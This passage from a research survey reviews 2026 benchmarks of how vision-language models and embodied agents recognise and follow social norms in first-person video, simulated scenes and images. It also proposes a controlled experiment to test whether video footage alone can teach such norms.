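In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) report newer scores on 543 of the same questions, selected because someone other than the wearer was doing something. They asked only for the action, and Gemini 3 Flash got 66.9 percent right. This is little evidence of progress over the earlier 53.9 percent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 61.4 percent on actions alone. The selected questions also seem to be easier, since GPT-4o scored 56.7 percent on them, compared with 45.1 percent for actions on the full set. Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-4o by 10 points, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had led it by 16.

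Jung and colleagues then replaced the fifth option, "None of the above," with an action from an unrelated clip in one version and with something a person in the same clip was doing in another.

| Fifth option | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: chose fifth option | Gemini 3 Flash: correct | Gemini 3 Flash: chose fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 56.7 | 11.0 | 66.9 | 2.6 |
| Action from another clip | 57.5 | 10.1 | 62.6 | 9.8 |
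| Action visible in the same clip | 42.4 | 35.0 | 32.4 | 51.6 |

In more than half the scenes, Gemini 3 Flash chose the action that somebody else was doing. The unrelated action had little effect, so having one more plausible option does not fully explain the models' problem.

Doing what others do is often right, though, as when everyone else is waiting in line. Jung and colleagues therefore built a test of 1,000 questions about photographs in which copying is always a mistake, because only one person can fill each role. In a picture of a baseball game taken from behind home plate, the model should act as the umpire rather than pick up a bat, since there is already a batter. GPT-5.4 got 66.1 percent right. It scored 94.3 percent when the right answer was to watch or listen, but 50.9 percent when the right answer was to do something. A person who answered 200 of the questions got 94.5 percent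 right.

This tests an agent's grasp of roles more than its grasp of norms, but an agent that confuses roles will misapply many norms. In a classroom, an agent in the role of a student might watch the teacher and conclude that it should stand up and talk.

When Jung and colleagues trained five downloadable models further on an existing dataset of instructions about first-person video, the models' average score fell from 29.9 to 18.2 percent. Guessing would have scored about 30 percent, so the trained models were drawn to wrong answers. Their scores on a separate test of understanding first-person scenes hardly changed. The researchers suggest that such footage usually shows the camera wearer's hands, so a model can learn to identify what the wearer is doing without working out what someone in that position should do. Robot developers rely on the same kind of footage. Training on questions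 like those in the test raised one model, Qwen3.5, from 29.0 to 75.2 percent, so the weakness is at least partly due to the kinds of questions in the training data.

### Reaching a goal without breaking an unstated rule

Multiple-choice questions also give away the right action by listing it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models an ordinary goal and left them to find an acceptable way to reach it. In one task, the agent has to get to a bin across the road, and a crosswalk is in view but not mentioned in the instruction. In another, the agent is visiting a friend who wants help finding a ball. The ball is in someone else's bedroom, and the instruction doesn't mention privacy.

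The researchers built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks. The model receives a first-person picture, a second picture with the objects numbered, the goal, and a list of available actions such as moving to an object, taking it or speaking to someone. It writes a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the model can revise the plan up to twice. Software scores separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it followed the norm. A model that mentions privacy but still walks into the bedroom gets no credit for mentioning it. Every scene has a known solution that meets both criteria.

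GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro attempted every scene. Across all 1,650 trials, the agents reached the goal in 67.4 percent, followed the norm in 24.7 percent, and did both in 20.3 percent. In 779 trials, or 47 percent, they reached the goal by breaking the norm.

Zhao and colleagues then added hints and left everything else unchanged. A category cue, which named a broad kind of norm, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9 percent. Stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8 percent. The models could therefore often carry out the right action but did not do so without a hint. The last of the four checks is meant to detect this difference between a model's answers and its actions.

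To see what kind of information was missing, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help. The first was a written description of the relevant parts of the scene. The second was five general norms that software retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 written norms. The third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model they had trained to suggest which norm might apply to the picture.

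| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Category of norm | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Specific rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Description of the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| NormPredictor's hint | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

The description worked almost as well as the rule, while the retrieved norms barely helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is identifying which parts of a scene matter, not a lack of general knowledge about norms. The result supports this conclusion, but some of the descriptions also included guidance, such as "You need to consider whether you should enter" in the one for the bedroom. The researchers also did not check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so retrieval may have failed because the software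 picked the wrong ones.

Retrieval did help in *EgoNormia*. Rezaei and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8 to 49.2 percent by giving it five solved questions from similar scenes, while five random ones raised it only to 41.3 percent. An example from a similar scene shows the model how a norm applies there, which it would have to work out for itself if given only a general norm.

Compliance varied widely between tasks. These are some of the averages for the three models.

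| Task | No hint | Category | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting a friend's belongings | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Giving way to another person | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Using the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Waiting in line | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Returning a mop after use | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Washing a used dish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |

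The zeros for the mop and the dish probably arose because both norms call for an extra step after the agent has reached its goal. A model that takes "Take a mop and clean it" literally will stop when the floor is clean. The low figures for waiting in line are more surprising, since text is full of complaints about people who push in. Stating the rule raised compliance to only about a third, and knowing the rule may not have been the obstacle, because the agent also had to find the end of the line.

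As hints became more explicit, agents overlooked the norm less often, but they more often gave up the goal to follow the norm or broke the norm to reach the goal. Such failures rose from 6.8 percent of trials with no hint to 21.9 percent with the specific rule. For example, telling agents not to interrupt a conversation raised compliance from 68.7 to 92.7 percent, but the share that also got directions fell from 56.0 to 42.7 percent.

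*NormAct* therefore tests action, and following most of its norms takes the agent extra time or effort, if only a longer route or a wait. But it has no matching scenes in which the norm doesn't apply, unlike *HAZARDARENA*, which pairs safe and hazardous tasks. An agent that asked permission before touching anything, including its own belongings, would do well on the task about respecting a friend's property. The scenes are also synthetic and short, and the three companies have since released stronger models.

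A model's answers to questions about norms may be a misleading guide to how it acts. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 98.75 percent of questions about five norms from text and 92.5 percent from images. The models and norms differ from those in *NormAct*, so the gap between 92.5 and 24.7 percent does not measure the difference between knowing a norm and acting on it. A tester could measure that difference by asking a model whether a guest should enter the bedroom, then sending the same model to look for the ball.

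### The same dilemma as text, caption and picture

A model may also be able to state a norm in words but fail to apply it to a picture. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* with the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that generates moral dilemmas and lets researchers change one detail at a time. Many of the dilemmas are about whether to sacrifice one group of people to save another.

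The six tested models received each dilemma in three forms. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it received a scene in the style of a video game, with the dilemma written inside the picture. In caption mode, it first described that picture and copied out the writing in it, then made its decision using only what it had written.

Caption mode helps separate the effects of two differences between a picture and a short text. The picture contains more detail, and it reaches the model as an image. A caption gives much of that extra detail in words. If a model decides differently in text and caption modes, the extra detail is the likely cause, whereas a difference between caption and image modes is likely due to the visual input itself.

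One experiment varied only the number of lives at stake, from ten lost for each one saved to ten saved for each one lost. With text, most models became more likely to act as the balance improved. LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 to about 0.6 with text, but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 with the picture, regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B hardly ever acted with text and almost always acted with the picture. Captions gave much the same results as text, so the extra detail in the picture doesn't explain the change.

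Preferences between groups also weakened with captions and nearly disappeared with pictures. In text mode, the models had strongly preferred saving people over animals, children over adults, and civilians over criminals. Not all of this is a loss, since they had also favored some groups in ways many people would not want, such as women over men. But a model that no longer distinguishes one death from ten fails a requirement of almost any moral view.

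Another of the study's results seems at odds with this. When the researchers varied the numbers and several personal characteristics together in a trolley problem, the characteristics accounted for 95 percent of the influences on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions in image mode, compared with 58 percent with captions. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures make models respond to combinations of features instead of single ones, which could explain why preferences looked flat when only one feature varied.

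Not every model showed the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the number of lives fairly consistently across the three forms, and the larger of two Qwen3-VL models was more consistent than the smaller. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that better training could close the gap.

Caption mode makes the model write about the scene before deciding, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of vision. Writing often helps models reason, and part of the gap may come from skipping that step when the model decides directly from the picture. Letting a model write the caption and still see the picture while it decides would separate the two explanations. The researchers found that models could read the text in the pictures with more than 95 percent accuracy, but a model that can copy out "ten people" may still give those words little weight when it also has a picture.

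Given this result, an agent that learns from video could fail a visual test for at least two reasons. It may never have learned the norm, or it may have learned it from text and not applied it to what it saw. Describing the same scene to it in words would help show which.

### What pictures hold that captions lose

Developers who replace video with captions assume that the captions keep the morally relevant details. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about when people need the image to judge an action. The researchers paired 8,444 computer-generated images with 21,977 written actions. Three people rated how acceptable each action was in the scene, from 1 to 5, and recorded whether they had relied on the text, the image or both.

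People rating the actions relied on the text alone for 4,027 actions, the image for 10,309 and both for 7,641, so they used the image in 82 percent of cases. One of the actions is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated. This sounds risky from the text alone, but the image shows a concerned adult, a visibly overheated person and a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral.

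Models made less use of the pictures. Park and colleagues took pairs of actions from the same image whose average ratings differed by at least one point, and checked whether each model ordered them as people did. Six models matched people's order on 53 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the prompt, where guessing would match 50 percent. One person's order matched that of the other two on 71.8 percent of pairs.

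The models' explanations often described the image. When an explanation seemed to rest on the image, the researchers replaced the image with a grey patch and asked again, and the rating often stayed the same. A tester who read only the explanations would have overestimated how much the ratings depended on the image.

However, *MM-SCALE* doesn't show that captions lose anything. The 82 percent is based on actions that people wrote or reviewed while looking at the pictures, and the paper compares having the image with not having it. The sentence about the concerned adult and the daylight conveys most of what makes the water acceptable.

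Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, compared pictures with captions directly. They used 2,941 photographs that about 2,000 people had rated for how blameworthy or praiseworthy the content was, and for how much it had to do with care, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity. Microsoft software wrote a caption for each photograph. The researchers then converted the photographs and captions into lists of numbers, fitted simple linear models to 80 percent of them, and predicted the ratings of the rest. They measured accuracy by

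R² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² ÷ Σ(rating − average rating)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating.

Averaged over the six ratings, the best model using only captions scored 0.433, while a model using the photographs scored 0.627. Adding the captions to the photographs raised the score only to 0.632, so the captions contained almost nothing useful that the photographs lacked. With colour removed, the photographs still gave a score of 0.586, so most of their advantage over captions did not come from colour.

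These captions left out much that affects people's moral reactions. A caption such as "a soldier hugging a child" omits the faces, the surroundings and what the two seem to feel. Ordinary automatic captions are therefore a poor substitute for pictures, but a longer description could include these details and might be an adequate one.

The photographs also did not provide moral knowledge without words. CLIP, the software that turned them into numbers, had learned from 400 million images paired with text. The linear models then learned from thousands of human ratings, which are numerical moral commentary. The study shows that pictures contain information about how people will judge them, but a learner with only the pictures would still have to discover which features people care about.

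### The control that would show what video taught

Success in any of these tests would not be evidence that a model had learned its norms from video, because all the models had already been trained on text or on images paired with text. A planner that uses a crosswalk, for example, has almost certainly been trained on text about crosswalks. Failure isn't evidence that video can't teach norms either, because none of these researchers trained a model on conduct-only footage. Comparing versions of a model trained on silent footage, on footage with sound and on labelled footage would also leave the source of the norms unclear if all three start from a text-pretrained model.

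One way round this is to reverse the norm on film and keep the reading the same. Researchers could hire actors to eat in the same cafeteria on two days. On one day, diners carry their trays to the rack even when they are late, and frown at anyone who doesn't. On the other, they leave their trays for a worker who prefers to collect them herself, and frown at anyone who carries one away. Nobody speaks, and the researchers blur any signs. They then train two identical copies of a model, one on each day's footage, and test both in the same new scenes. What the copies have read is the same, so on average any difference between them comes from the footage:

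effect of the footage = P(returns tray | rack footage) − P(returns tray | table footage)

Suppose the copy that saw trays go to the rack returns its own tray in 85 of 100 scenes where doing so is inconvenient. If the other copy returns its tray in 80, the footage contributed only 5 percentage points, and the rest came from elsewhere, probably text. The footage contributed 65 points if the other copy returns its tray in only 20.

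A third copy of the model would help to separate a norm from a habit. It would be trained on footage in which diners use the rack just as often, but only because it stands beside the only exit, and nobody minds when a tray is left on a table. If this copy does as well as the copy trained on the norm in scenes where returning a tray is inconvenient, the model has probably learned what people do rather than what they expect of each other.

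This experiment could show that footage teaches norms to a model that already understands language, but not that footage is enough by itself, because the model may have needed text to learn that a frown means disapproval. To test whether footage is enough, researchers would have to train a model from scratch without text at any stage. That rules out captions, written instructions, image models trained with text, such as CLIP, and using a language model to choose the clips. They should also train a text-pretrained model on the same footage to see how much the text pretraining adds.

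A model that had never seen text couldn't follow a written instruction, so the tester would have to show it a picture of the goal, such as the street outside the cafeteria. It couldn't answer questions either, so the tester could show it a man walking away from his tray and measure the probability it assigns to a frown in the next few seconds, much as Köster and Hepach measured infants' surprise from their pupils.

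Such a model might fail because it was too small or had seen too little video to understand people at all. Researchers should also test whether it can predict simpler things, such as where a diner with a full tray will walk. Failure on the tray norm would be evidence against learning norms from video alone only if the model passed those simpler tests.
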